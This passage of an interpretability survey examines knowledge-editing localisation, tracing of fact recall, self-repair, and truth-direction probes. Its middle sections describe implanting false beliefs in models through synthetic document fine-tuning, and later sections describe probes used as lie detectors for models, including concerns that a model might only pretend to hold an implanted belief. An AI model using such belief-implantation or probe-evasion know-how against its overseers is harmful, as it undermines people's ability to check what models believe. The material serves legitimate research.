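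These first figures are less damning than they look. ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation left for tracing to predict, and much of what the choice of layer explains is presumably the poor result at the last one. The stronger evidence comes from the researchers' attempts to rescue the link. Perhaps knowing where a fact is helps with some other kind of edit, so they tried four variants of the task, here for the prompt "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in":

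| Task | What the edit should achieve |
| --- | --- |
| Error injection (the original task) | The model answers "Sweden" |
| Tracing reversal | The model gives the answer it would give if noise garbled the name |
| Fact erasure | "Spain" becomes less likely |
| Fact amplification | "Spain" becomes more likely |
| Fact forcing | The model answers "Spain" even when noise garbles the name |

They ran each task with ROME, with MEMIT (which spreads the change over several layers) and with ordinary fine-tuning of one layer or five. Across these combinations, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average. That left much more to explain, but tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points. It helped most in fact forcing, the task most like tracing, but even there, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than using the tracing results to choose one.

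Hase and colleagues still consider tracing useful for showing where the model carries factual information while it processes a text, but not for showing where a change to the weights works best. Because information builds up over many layers, an edit at one layer might override what others contribute.

### How an edit can work where nothing was stored

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) offers a mechanism for such overriding. A hypothetical MLP with two neurons, which plays no part in locating landmarks, illustrates it. The first neuron outputs 1 for the Eiffel Tower and −1 for the Colosseum, but its outgoing weights are zero, so the difference has no effect. The second always outputs 0, but a negative output would push the answer towards "Rome". The layer's state is (1, 0) for the Eiffel Tower and (−1, 0) for the Colosseum.

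Copying the Colosseum's whole state into the Eiffel Tower run changes nothing, as expected from an idle layer. Copying only the part along the direction (1, 1) does change the answer. The coefficient of that part is half the sum of the state's two numbers, so it goes from ½ to −½, and the state becomes (0, −1). This activates the second neuron, and the model answers "Rome". The intervention has used a difference in the first neuron, which doesn't affect the answer by itself, to activate a pathway that the model never used.

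Real MLPs have plenty of room for this. In GPT-2 Small, the second matrix takes 3,072 numbers to 768, so at least three-quarters of the dimensions of the neurons' activation space have no effect on the output. The experiments found such directions for facts in GPT-2 XL, and showed that ROME edits in layers 20 to 35 closely resemble interventions of this kind. Removing the component with no effect of its own cut the interventions' rewrite scores to below 0.001. Switching on an idle pathway is a good way to edit a model, but the edit's success doesn't show that the layer held the fact. Workable rank-one edits should exist in most MLPs that lie between the components passing a fact along.

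Two studies from 2026 further complicate the choice of layer. In examples from *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), a tool for exploring edits, tracing placed the Eiffel Tower's location at layers 16, 12 and 20 for three different wordings. These are single examples, but they matter because ROME has to edit one layer. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compared tracing with editing in models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. Across layers, tracing and editing success correlated at 0.98 in LLaDA but only 0.33 in Dream, where edits still worked in layers past those that tracing picked out. Tracing and editing success can therefore agree, but this can't be assumed for a new model.

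### Random places can work just as well

A successful edit at the supposed location is weak evidence that the fact is stored there unless comparable edits elsewhere fail. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) ran this control for truthfulness in general, not for single facts. It used inference-time intervention (ITI), a steering method that trains a probe on each attention head, picks the heads whose activations best separate true from false answers, and adds a vector pointing from false towards true to each one. Steering 16 of Alpaca-7B's 1,024 heads, chosen this way, made its answers more truthful. Steering 16 random heads the same way worked much worse, which seems to show that the chosen heads are special.

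The comparison isn't fair, however, because ITI computes its steering vectors from the same activations it uses to choose the heads. A head with a weak probe also gets a noisy vector, so a poor result there may reflect a poor intervention. A fair test would compare the best possible intervention at each site.

To approximate it, *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* used a training method that raises the probability of truthful answers relative to false ones, but let it add a vector only through the selected heads. The score multiplied truthfulness by informativeness, since a model can avoid saying anything false by always declining to answer. The trained intervention did about as well at the 16 chosen heads as tuning the output matrices of all the heads, and it often did just as well at 16 random heads. Of 24 random heads tested one at a time, five matched tuning all the heads,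 and none of those five had high probe accuracy.

These edits are less local than they sound, because the trained vector enters through a single head but its strength depends on the outputs of all 32 heads in that layer. The experiment also covers only one behaviour in one fairly small model. Still, if five of 24 random heads can control truthfulness, then controlling it through a head can't show that the head stores it. The chosen heads kept a slight advantage in multiple-choice tests, where the model scores fixed answers instead of writing its own, so they may have some connection to what the model treats as true. Successful steering is not evidence of that connection.

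### A changed belief or a changed sentence?

So far, an edit has counted as successful if the model gives the new answer to a question or a close rephrasing of it. A person who came to believe that a musician had another brother would also change related beliefs. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) tested whether editing a fact in a model also changes its answers about related facts.

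One of their examples gives the musician Prince a false sibling, Nicholas Carminowe. If the model takes this in, then:

- Carminowe's siblings should now include Prince, since being a sibling works in both directions.
- The professions of Prince's siblings should include Carminowe's.
- The siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records should include Carminowe, because Prince founded it.
- Prince Roger Nelson, which is Prince's full name, should have the same new sibling.
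- Tyka Nelson should still be Prince's sibling, and Prince's mother should be the same person as before.

The researchers counted only successful edits, and only related questions whose supporting facts the model could already state correctly. A low score therefore means that the model failed to connect the new fact with old ones. ROME, MEMIT and a third method, MEND, averaged between 38% and 66% across the models and sets of facts. Edits nearly always carried over to other names for the subject. The models did much worse on logical consequences, such as the reversed sibling relation, especially for well-known subjects. With ROME on GPT-J, accuracy on these consequences was 53.8% for randomly chosen facts and 5.5% for facts about popular subjects, which have more connections to update.

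When GPT-2 XL failed after a ROME edit, it gave the original answer in 27% of cases, avoided answering in 31%, and was wrong in some new way in 42%. The edit had disrupted related knowledge without making it consistent with the new fact.

Stating the new fact in the prompt after "Imagine that", with the weights unchanged, worked better than editing, beating ROME by 29 points on average on LLaMA-7B. The model could evidently draw many of the consequences when the prompt stated the fact, so weak reasoning doesn't explain most of the gap. More likely, the edited matrix supplies the new fact when the model processes "Prince" and must name a sibling, but not when it processes "Carminowe" or must combine two facts.

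This doesn't refute localisation, because a model may store the two directions of a relation separately, as Meng and colleagues suggested. But it does mean that these methods edit something smaller than what people usually call a belief. It is closer to a tendency to produce a certain object after a certain subject, which fits the one-way edits that Niu and colleagues found.

### How deep an implanted belief goes

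In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) turned these concerns into a three-part measure of belief depth. Generality is whether the model uses an implanted belief in indirectly related tasks, and robustness is whether the belief survives scrutiny and argument. Internal representation is how closely the activations for the implanted claim resemble those for claims the model learned in ordinary training.

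Researchers implanted 24 false facts, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B, including that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. To test how generally the model applied this belief, they asked it to program a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery, and estimate a bakery's equipment maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run. To test how robust the belief was, they told the model it had just learned something false and should answer from first principles, or had a second model argue against the belief for four turns.

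The narrow weight edits used AlphaEdit, a later method that, like ROME, links a subject's key to a new value. They consistently did poorly, and often implanted one aspect of a fact without creating a coherent belief. Persuasive system prompts got models to apply the false fact in related tasks, but the models often gave it up when challenged. The most successful method was synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF), which trains the model on tens of thousands of invented articles, textbook passages and reports written as if the fact were true. Models generally applied these beliefs in related tasks and kept them when challenged, except when the beliefs contradicted basic knowledge. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law in physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text.

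The two methods differed in the material they used as well as in how widely they changed the model, so we can't conclude from comparing them that local changes produce shallow beliefs and global changes deep ones. AlphaEdit takes short claims with a clear subject and object, so the researchers had to break a detailed story into such claims. Adding more rewordings of each claim didn't reliably help. SDF used 40,000 documents, and their variety mattered. When the researchers kept the number of documents fixed but used paraphrases of a single description, the model answered direct questions just as well but applied the belief less widely. They also found that rank-one updates implanted strong beliefs if training ran for ten passes through the documents instead of one. These updates usually change matrices in many layers, so the result doesn't show that changing one place is enough, only that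 a mathematically simple change can produce a deep belief if the training covers enough situations.

The internal evidence depends on how strict the test is. Ordinary truth probes classified most of the false claims as true after either SDF or prompting, although prompted beliefs tended to collapse under challenge. Slocum and colleagues then implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller model and trained probes to tell false statements from true ones, testing each probe on a subject it had not seen. These probes caught most of the implanted falsehoods, but missed all the SDF facts about events after the model's training data ended and three of the five about earlier events. Detecting a falsehood this way doesn't prove that the model disbelieves it, because synthetic documents leave other traces, such as unusually frequent expressions of surprise.

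A model trained with SDF might also be only pretending to believe a fact. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that checking whether SDF has worked is as hard as finding out what any model believes, because both require ruling out role-play. Slocum and colleagues partly address this by testing a model that was told to pretend a fact was true. It usually answered direct questions as if the fact were true, but did so much less often when also told to scrutinise its reasoning. SDF models mostly kept treating the fact as true under the same scrutiny.

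A belief can pass many tests of depth while being active but not stored in the weights, so depth is little guide to where the content is. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) trained a model on documents about thousands of false facts, each document preceded by its fact in a special tag. They then used the tag to present facts the model had never seen. On simple questions, the share of responses that acted on the new fact without citing the prompt rose from 0.09 before training to 0.65 with 100 training facts and 0.86 with 10,000. Words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared in a readout of the middle layers about as rarely as they did for true statements. These beliefs gave way under push-back more easily than SDF beliefs, but the two kinds behaved similarly on several other tests. The content of each new fact came from the prompt, and training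 had changed what the model does with a fact in the tag.

SDF also changes beliefs it was not meant to change. In *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) used it to give the chat model Qwen3-14B various hidden behaviours, such as a concern for animal welfare. On average, the trained models gave Harry Potter a 55% chance of being real, up from 1% before training. This fell to 25% when they trained the same change on the model's pre-chat version and then added it to the chat model. In a separate trial with five false facts, this procedure implanted the facts somewhat less strongly (82 against 93 out of 100) but avoided 73% of the drift towards treating made-up things as real. SDF therefore achieves its depth partly by sacrificing precision, which local edits were supposed to provide.

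### What a defender of localisation can still say

A weak link between tracing and editing leaves open whether tracing found where a fact is stored, since an edit in one layer may override a fact stored in another. A place can also control an answer just because information passes through it. For example, changing the residual stream at the last token can change any answer, but the stream holds only activations. If recall takes several steps, tracing and editing may also identify different ones.

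Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, argue that the problem is how researchers choose where to edit. Methods like causal tracing select the components that most affect the output, so they may favour the late ones that extract an answer and put it into words. Editing those can change what the model says while leaving the underlying information intact. Guo and colleagues instead targeted the MLPs that first add the information to the subject's vector. For athletes, they trained probes to read each athlete's sport at every layer and chose the layers where accuracy rose fastest. For more varied facts, they traced which MLPs feed into the components that write out the answer.

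They then fine-tuned only the selected parts of three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using the same number of weights for each localised method. In line with Hase and colleagues, editing places chosen by their effect on the output worked no better than editing the whole model, and sometimes worked worse. Edits to the fact-lookup MLPs held up better when the question became multiple choice. They also did better in a relearning test, in which the researchers retrained the edited model on the true answers for half of the edited facts and checked whether it recovered the other half. If it did, the edit had probably hidden the original information rather than removed it from the weights.

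This is better evidence about storage than a high rewrite score, because it bears on whether the old fact is gone. Guo and colleagues also compared their chosen layers with randomly selected MLPs, so the advantage doesn't come merely from editing MLPs. But they edited several layers at once, and the athletes played only three sports, so the result is evidence that fact lookup happens in a band of layers, not that each fact has a separate location.

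## Does recalling a fact depend on one place or on several routes?

Guo and colleagues' editing results suggest that a model looks up a fact in a band of layers. The results don't show what each layer contributes, or whether the model could reach the same answer another way if some of those layers failed. Researchers study this by blocking or replacing activations while the model answers a question, to trace how it retrieves the fact.

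### From the name to the answer

Most researchers now start from the account that a model completes "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple" in three stages. Early attention heads gather the parts of the name at its last token, "Music". MLPs then add information about the company to the vector there. Finally, heads in later layers extract the requested fact and move it to the end of the prompt.

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) provide much of the evidence in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, a study of GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. They stopped the last token from attending to chosen earlier tokens, over a window of nine layers in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J. Blocking the subject's tokens in the middle and upper layers cut the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking the remaining tokens, which express the relation (such as ownership), cut it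 by 35% to 45%, and the layers where this mattered most came earlier. The last token therefore receives information about the relation first and about the subject afterwards.

To see what the subject's vector contains, researchers converted it into a ranking of words at each layer and counted how many of the top 50 appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject. For Iron Man, the top words in GPT-2 XL included "Marvel", "Stark" and "armor". The share of top-50 words found in the passages rose to nearly half in the upper layers, compared with about 4% for the average of the name's input vectors. Early MLPs produced most of the increase. When the name comes first in the sentence, this process doesn't depend on which fact is requested, because the model processes the name without access to later words.

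Attention heads extracted the answer in about 70% of predictions, and these heads often stored the link between subject and answer in their own weights. So even in this orderly account, two kinds of component hold factual information.

*Relation Before Entity* (2026) reports that the relation takes effect at the last token in the middle layers, and the particular subject only in late layers. It found this order in four model architectures, for tenses and plurals as well as facts. The components involved may vary more between models. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, repeated causal tracing on 17 models. Restoring early MLP outputs did most to recover the correct answer in GPT and LLaMA models, while restoring early attention outputs did most in Qwen models. The Qwen result is less secure, because corrupting only those attention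 outputs in an otherwise restored run made little difference. Choe and colleagues then zeroed the outputs of five layers at a time, and the results again suggested that attention mattered more.

### Adding up partial answers

The extraction stage is also less tidy than the account suggests. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up the Facts*, used the fact that a word's final score is a sum over components, and split each head's contribution by the tokens it came from. They worked mainly with Pythia-2.8B, on prompts such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of". Some heads read from the subject and raise the scores of words connected with the Colosseum. Others read from the relation and raise the scores of many countries, whatever the subject. Only the right answer gets both kinds of support, as in this example with invented numbers:

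| Contribution to the score (illustrative) | Italy | Rome | Spain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Heads reading the subject | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Heads reading the relation | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 4 | 2 | 2 |

Mixed heads do both, and MLPs also raise the scores of words of the right type. The question has little effect on the subject heads. One of them still raises the score of "basketball" when the prompt is "Michael Jordan is from the country of". In the table, half of Italy's score comes from heads that contribute no information specific to the Colosseum, so a component can be essential to the answer without holding the fact.

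A team at Google DeepMind tried to work out the enrichment stage neuron by neuron. They studied how Pythia-2.8B names the sport that an athlete plays (baseball, basketball or American football), and reduced the lookup to five consecutive MLPs that could do it with 86% accuracy. They found evidence against the simplest hypothesis, that individual neurons respond to a full name, such as "Michael" followed by "Jordan", and then write out every fact the model has stored about that person. If that were so, the five MLPs should work independently, but blocking the connections between them damaged performance. The same neurons should also matter for every fact about Jordan, but when the team removed neurons one at a time and tested nine such facts, a neuron's effect on one fact was almost unrelated to its effect on another.

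The team found one neuron that was more active for a baseball player than for another athlete about 89% of the time, and removing it made the model noticeably worse on baseball players. But the neuron accounted for only part of the lookup, and it also responded to unrelated text. The team says it mostly failed to explain the mechanism, but its results show that the lookup takes several steps that build on each other.

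### Why removing a part can mislead

Researchers can test whether a component matters by removing it and measuring how the model's output changes. This test understates the component's importance if the rest of the network compensates for the loss, which is called self-repair.

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, came across this kind of backup in GPT-2 Small while studying sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". They traced the behaviour to 26 attention heads, including some "name movers" that copy the right name to the output. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report that the intact model scores "Mary" 2.57 above "John", and that removing the three main name movers changes this margin by only 0.28 because eight backup heads make up for the loss. Removing the main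 heads and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. Tests on single heads therefore underestimate both groups, the main heads because other heads compensate for their loss and the backups because they do little until the main heads are gone. Gong and colleagues prove that measurements on the intact model may not distinguish a fully dormant backup from an irrelevant component.

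When a layer is removed during factual recall, later layers can partly compensate. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) removed whole layers, one at a time, from a 7-billion-parameter model as it completed 1,209 factual prompts. When they removed an attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more, and late MLPs, which normally lower the leading answer's score, lowered it less. Together, these two responses restored about 70% of the lost score at the middle layers, where compensation was strongest.

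To illustrate the second response, suppose an early component adds 1.0 to the right answer's score, and a later MLP reacts by subtracting 0.7. Removing the early component also removes the reaction, so the score falls by only 0.3. The experimenter would conclude that the component contributed 0.3, and might say the MLP had repaired the damage when it had only stopped subtracting.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found that when a single attention head is removed, the rest of the model partly compensates on average. They saw this on ordinary text in several model families. The amount varied greatly between tokens, and sometimes more than made up for the removed head. Some of the compensation came from rescaling rather than from backups. Before computing the final scores, a model divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. Removing a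 head usually makes the residual stream smaller, so the division leaves the remaining contributions larger than before. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this offsets around 30% of a head's direct contribution.

The newest study suggests that much of the rest is not really repair either. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, asked four models whether statements were true or false, and found one or two neurons in each that carried just over half of the effect on the verdict. They gradually weakened these neurons' signal and then reversed it, instead of deleting the neurons. Of 81 later units that the signal could reach, 68 responded in proportion from the start, whereas a backup that waits for a failure should do nothing until the signal falls below some level. Of those 68, 52 oppose the signal in the normal model and oppose it less as it weakens. Seven of the ten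 heads they could test in the Mary-and-John task fitted the same pattern. The 81 units were chosen for their connection with words for truth and falsity, and the main experiment covers only one task, so the study doesn't rule out dormant backups elsewhere.

If Ahmad and colleagues are right, compensation is weaker evidence for a second store of knowledge than it seems. A component that normally suppresses an answer can restore it by suppressing it less, without containing any of the information behind it. To establish that there is a second route, researchers have to show that the model can compute the answer through it.

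### Tracing the steps for Angela Merkel

In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg tried to do this for the enrichment stage in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. For each model, they took 2,000 prompts that it completed correctly, such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", and looked for the layers that have to process the name before the model can answer "German".

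The first operation, *lock*, finds where this processing can stop. It holds the vectors at the name's tokens fixed after some layer, while the rest of the model runs as usual. If the model still answers "German", the name needs no processing beyond that layer. The path ends at the earliest layer where this works.

The second operation, *isolate*, finds which of the layers up to that point are necessary. The researchers also run "The mother tongue of Bill Gates is", whose answer is "English". They then pass Merkel's vectors only through a chosen set of layers, each taking its input directly from the one before it in the set, and fill the layers in between with activations from the Gates run. If the model still answers "German", the skipped layers weren't necessary.

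The search starts from the name's input vectors and jumps as far up as it can without changing the answer. In the researchers' illustration, locking works from layer 9. A jump to layer 5 fails because the model then outputs "English", but a jump to layer 4 succeeds. From there the search can jump to layer 8, which gives a path of two layers.

To look for alternatives, Hochman and colleagues ran the search again without requiring the path to end by the layer that *lock* had found. This allowed longer jumps and the use of deeper layers.

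| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Layers in the model | 32 | 36 |
| Mean layer where the main path ends | 4.61 | 7.97 |
| Mean length of the main path, counting the input vectors as one step | 5.91 | 7.97 |
| Main paths that skip at least one layer | 33.1% | 78.6% |
| Facts with a different, alternative path | 80.1% | 82.7% |
| Mean layer where the alternative path ends | 13.93 | 18.06 |
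| Mean length of the alternative path | 9.47 | 10.47 |

For about a third of the prompts in each model, the researchers could also join the beginning of the main path to the end of the alternative one and still get the right answer.

They then tested the vectors produced at the end of a path. In a knockout test, they let the main path run to its end, then replaced the name's vectors with those for the other person from there on. The model lost the right answer in over 99% of cases, so it depends on what the path produces. In an injection test, they gave the path's own layers the wrong name but supplied the finished vectors to all the later layers. This failed for 44.5% of main paths in Llama and 56.1% in Qwen, and for about 77% of alternative paths in both models.

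Information about Bill Gates that later words in the prompt had already picked up from the lower layers does not fully explain the failures. When the researchers put the finished vectors into every layer, leaving no trace of Gates, the model still failed for 37% of Llama's main paths and 63% of Qwen's. They attribute this to some layers on a path also sending information about the name directly to later tokens, before the path is complete. About half of Llama's main paths and 64% of Qwen's needed at least one layer to do this. Around 15% of all paths needed the very first layer to do it, when the model should have had little time to look anything up, so those layers may be sending the person's identity and not yet the answer.

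### How distributed is the result?

Hochman and colleagues conclude that models store a fact across several layers, which have to process the name together. But their figures are also consistent with more localised storage. Llama's main paths end, on average, within the first fifth of the network, and two-thirds of them skip no layers, as we would expect if a compact band of early layers did the lookup. The term "non-contiguous" fits Qwen's paths much better than Llama's.

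A layer can be necessary for recall without storing any part of the fact. As the researchers acknowledge, it may just put the name's vector into a form that another layer can use. They tested for one such preparatory step by trying to decode the person's full name from the vectors along the path, and succeeded for only 12.9% of Llama's main paths and 9.1% of Qwen's. Recall evidently doesn't require a state that can be decoded with this method, though the model could still represent the person's identity in another form.

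A more serious problem is that *lock* freezes only the name's tokens. Later attention heads still run, and Geva and colleagues found that such heads often contain links between subjects and answers. If a head's weights link Merkel to German, the name's vectors only have to identify her, and the path will end as soon as they do. The early end points may therefore mark where the vectors identify Merkel, with later layers still supplying some of the factual information.

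The search method also affects the numbers, because it greedily takes the longest jump available at each step and never backtracks. A shorter first jump might have led to a shorter path, and there may be many more routes than the two it looks for. The choice of filler activations affects the depth of the steps more than their number. When the researchers replaced the Gates activations with copies of Merkel's own vectors from the path, path lengths barely changed, but Llama's alternative paths ended at layer 17.73 on average instead of 13.93.

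The 80.1% and 82.7% include every path that differs from the main one, even if the two share layers. The alternative paths rely more on deeper layers overall, but that isn't enough to show that the model holds two separate copies of each fact. The researchers also don't know whether a model uses these paths when nobody interferes with it, and suggest that the paths could be remnants of training.

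Hochman and colleagues think their results may explain why Hase and colleagues found so little connection between tracing and editing. If recall takes several steps, an edit could succeed by changing any necessary step, wherever the model stores the fact. This is plausible, but they didn't edit any weights to test it. It also can't be the whole explanation, because edits to GPT-J worked at nearly every layer Hase and colleagues tried, including some well above the early band where the main paths usually end.

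### Many steps, many routes or no location

The word "distributed" covers three different claims here. One is that recall takes many steps. Hochman and colleagues' paths and the dependence between MLPs in the athlete study both support this. But each of those steps can still happen in an identifiable place.

A model may also have many routes to the same fact. The alternative paths show that a model can be made to use a second route. Stronger evidence that models actually do so comes from changing the form of the question. In *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) searched four models for small sets of neurons and heads that a model needs for one fact in one format, such as an open question or multiple choice. For countries' official languages in OLMo-2-7B, removing such a set lowered accuracy on its own fact and format by 29% to 89%. Accuracy on the same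 fact in other formats, and on other facts in the same format, fell by at most 8%. The search rewarded this kind of separation, so the results show that separable sets exist, but not that the formats share no neurons or heads.

Evidence from training, which doesn't involve searching for components, also suggests that recall depends on several routes. Elhelo and colleagues examined OLMo-3-7B at 105 saved stages of its training, looking for cases where it had learned a fact in one format and could already handle a second format in general. In 47.9% of these cases, it still couldn't produce the fact in the second format.

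Models also seem to combine these routes when they write out their reasoning before answering. When Gemma-2-9B was asked for the countries of landmarks, removing the components for a different format reduced accuracy by at most 8% for direct answers but by 11% to 31% for reasoned answers. The components for the format in question were still in place, so the model was already using the others alongside them, rather than only as a backup.

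The claim that a fact has no location is much stronger, and evidence of many steps or many routes would not establish it. A fact could have several locations, one for each way of asking. Elhelo and colleagues' results count somewhat against the claim, since each of their sets is small and fairly specific to one fact. To establish it, researchers would need evidence that removing a limited set of weights, even one covering every route, cannot delete that fact and leave others intact. Hochman and colleagues changed only activations, so their results can't provide this evidence.

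## Is truth represented by one direction or by many?

After a language model reads a statement, its activations may represent the statement as true or false. If they always do so in the same way, a single direction in activation space should separate true from false statements, whether they are about cities, arithmetic or Spanish vocabulary. Researchers have found directions that work across many subjects, but these directions can fail badly on other statements, including simple ones that contain "not".

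### How to find a truth direction

The researcher starts with pairs of statements that differ in truth but in little else, such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet". The researcher runs the model on each statement and saves the residual-stream vector at one layer, usually at the last token, because only that token's vector can contain information from the whole sentence.

When measuring truth at the last token, it helps to end each sentence with a full stop. Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, found that without one, truth seemed slightly readable even from the input vectors, before any layer had run. The last token was then the answer itself, so the measurement picked up the difference between words like "star" and "planet". With a full stop, the true and false sentences end in the same token, so any difference between their vectors at that token must come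 from earlier in the sentence.

The simplest way to get a direction from the saved vectors is a difference of means:

direction = (mean vector of the true statements) − (mean vector of the false statements)

A statement's score is the dot product of its vector x with this direction. Logistic regression instead fits weights w and a constant b so that 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(w·x + b)) is close to 1 for true statements and 0 for false ones.

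Difference of means and logistic regression can give different directions. Suppose a layer's state is t(1, 0) + f(1, 1), where t is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and f is an unrelated feature that is equally often 1 and −1. The difference of means is (2, 0), and adding it to a false statement's state gives the state of a true statement with the same f. But scores along this direction depend on t + f, so a true statement with f = −1 and a false one with f = 1 get the same score. Logistic regression tends towards (1, −1), along which the score is t regardless of f. This direction is better for reading truth but worse for changing it, because adding it to a false statement's state also lowers f by 1.

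*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) uses a one-layer transformer to show how learning to predict text can produce a truth direction. The transformer learned from text in which true statements tend to appear together, as do false ones, so judging whether earlier statements are true helps to predict later ones. It first memorised individual facts and only later learned to separate true from false linearly.

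### The first probes

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, looked for a truth direction without telling the probe which statements were true. They answered each question both ways, as in "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and trained a probe to give the two versions probabilities p₁ and p₂ that make this quantity small:

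(p₁ + p₂ − 1)² + min(p₁, p₂)²

The first term penalises inconsistency and the second penalises uncertainty. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25, and 0.9 and 0.9 give 1.45. Averaged over five models and ten datasets, the probes were right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers. When the prompt included wrongly answered questions, UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the probe's accuracy stayed above 82%. So a model's activations can contain usable information about the right answer even when its output is wrong.

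In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) tested whether a probe trained on statements labelled true or false would work on a topic it had never seen. They wrote or collected 6,084 statements on six topics, trained the probe on five and tested it on the sixth. Average accuracy was between 71% and 83%, depending on the model. The probe was a small neural network with three hidden layers, so the results show that the information carries over between topics, but not that it lies along a direction.

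The case for a truth direction comes mainly from *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023), which studied the LLaMA-2 models using short, unambiguous statements. Marks and Tegmark first used activation patching to find which activations affect the model's judgement of a statement. They ran the model on the false statement "The city of Chicago is in Canada" and on the true version with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago", then copied activations between the two runs. The activations over the statement's last word and full stop influenced whether the model called it true.

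Directions they found there worked well across subjects. In the 13- and 70-billion-parameter models, probes trained only on comparisons between numbers, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", were over 95% accurate on statements about what Spanish words mean. The probes were also detecting more than how likely the text was. After "The city of Paris is not in", the larger model gives "France" a higher probability than any other country, so false negated sentences tend to be more probable than true ones. Probes trained to separate likely from unlikely text did worse than chance on some datasets of negated sentences.

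Marks and Tegmark also added the directions to the model's activations while it was labelling statements as TRUE or FALSE. On their scale, 0 means no effect and 1 means that the model labelled false statements TRUE as confidently as it did true ones. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the difference-of-means direction from statements about cities and their negations scored 0.85, while the logistic regression direction from the same statements scored 0.33. The two kinds of probe classified the test statements about equally well, so this looks like a real case of the gap between reading and changing in the two-number example.

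### The trouble with "not"

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt the two earlier kinds of probe for a LLaMA model with about 30 billion parameters. At one late layer, probes in the style of Azaria and Mitchell were 82.1% accurate on scientific statements such as "The earth orbits the sun", but only 37.3% accurate on negations such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Adding 550 labelled negations about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negations only to 56.8%.

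Probes trained with Burns and colleagues' label-free method scored between 50% and 57%, where 50% is the lowest possible score. They had usually learned to detect whether the sentence contained a negation. A probe can satisfy the training formula almost perfectly by giving every plain sentence a high probability and every negated one a low probability, regardless of which sentences are true.

Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had probably found a feature that correlates with truth in ordinary statements but not in general. That explanation does not easily account for the 37% accuracy on negated sentences. A probe that detected nothing relevant in those sentences should get about half of them right, so one that gets well over half wrong has detected something connected with truth, but with the sign reversed.

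### Two directions

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained the reversal by splitting the truth signal into two parts. They approximated the activation for a statement as

activation = mean + t·G + t·p·P

The mean is over statements on the same topic. The number t is 1 if the statement is true and −1 if it is false, and the polarity p is 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. G is a general truth direction, which points from false to true in both affirmative and negated statements. P points from false to true in affirmative statements and from true to false in negated ones.

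Suppose that G and P are perpendicular, with lengths 1 and 2. Among affirmative statements p is always 1, so the activation is mean + t(G + P), and a difference of means will find the direction G + P. After subtracting the mean, the score of any statement along this direction is

(t·G + t·p·P) · (G + P) = t × 1² + t × p × 2² = t + 4tp

| Statement | t | p | Score along G + P | Score along G |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
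| True affirmative: "The Earth orbits the Sun" | 1 | 1 | 1 + 4 = 5 | 1 |
| False affirmative: "The Sun orbits the Earth" | −1 | 1 | −1 − 4 = −5 | −1 |
| True negation: "The Sun does not orbit the Earth" | 1 | −1 | 1 − 4 = −3 | 1 |
| False negation: "The Earth does not orbit the Sun" | −1 | −1 | −1 + 4 = 3 | −1 |

The probe classifies every affirmative statement correctly and every negated statement incorrectly. A probe along G gets all four right, although its scores are smaller and noise would affect them more.

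In general, a true negation scores (length of G)² − (length of P)² along G + P. A probe trained on affirmative statements will therefore work on negations if G is longer, get them backwards if P is longer, and do no better than chance if they are equally long. This explains results that had seemed inconsistent. For example, Marks and Tegmark found that plain and negated statements about cities separated along roughly perpendicular lines at one layer of their 13-billion-parameter model. Those lines are G + P and G − P, which are perpendicular when G and P are equally long. The relative lengths of G and P change with depth, and *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) reports that truth directions in general depend strongly on the layer.

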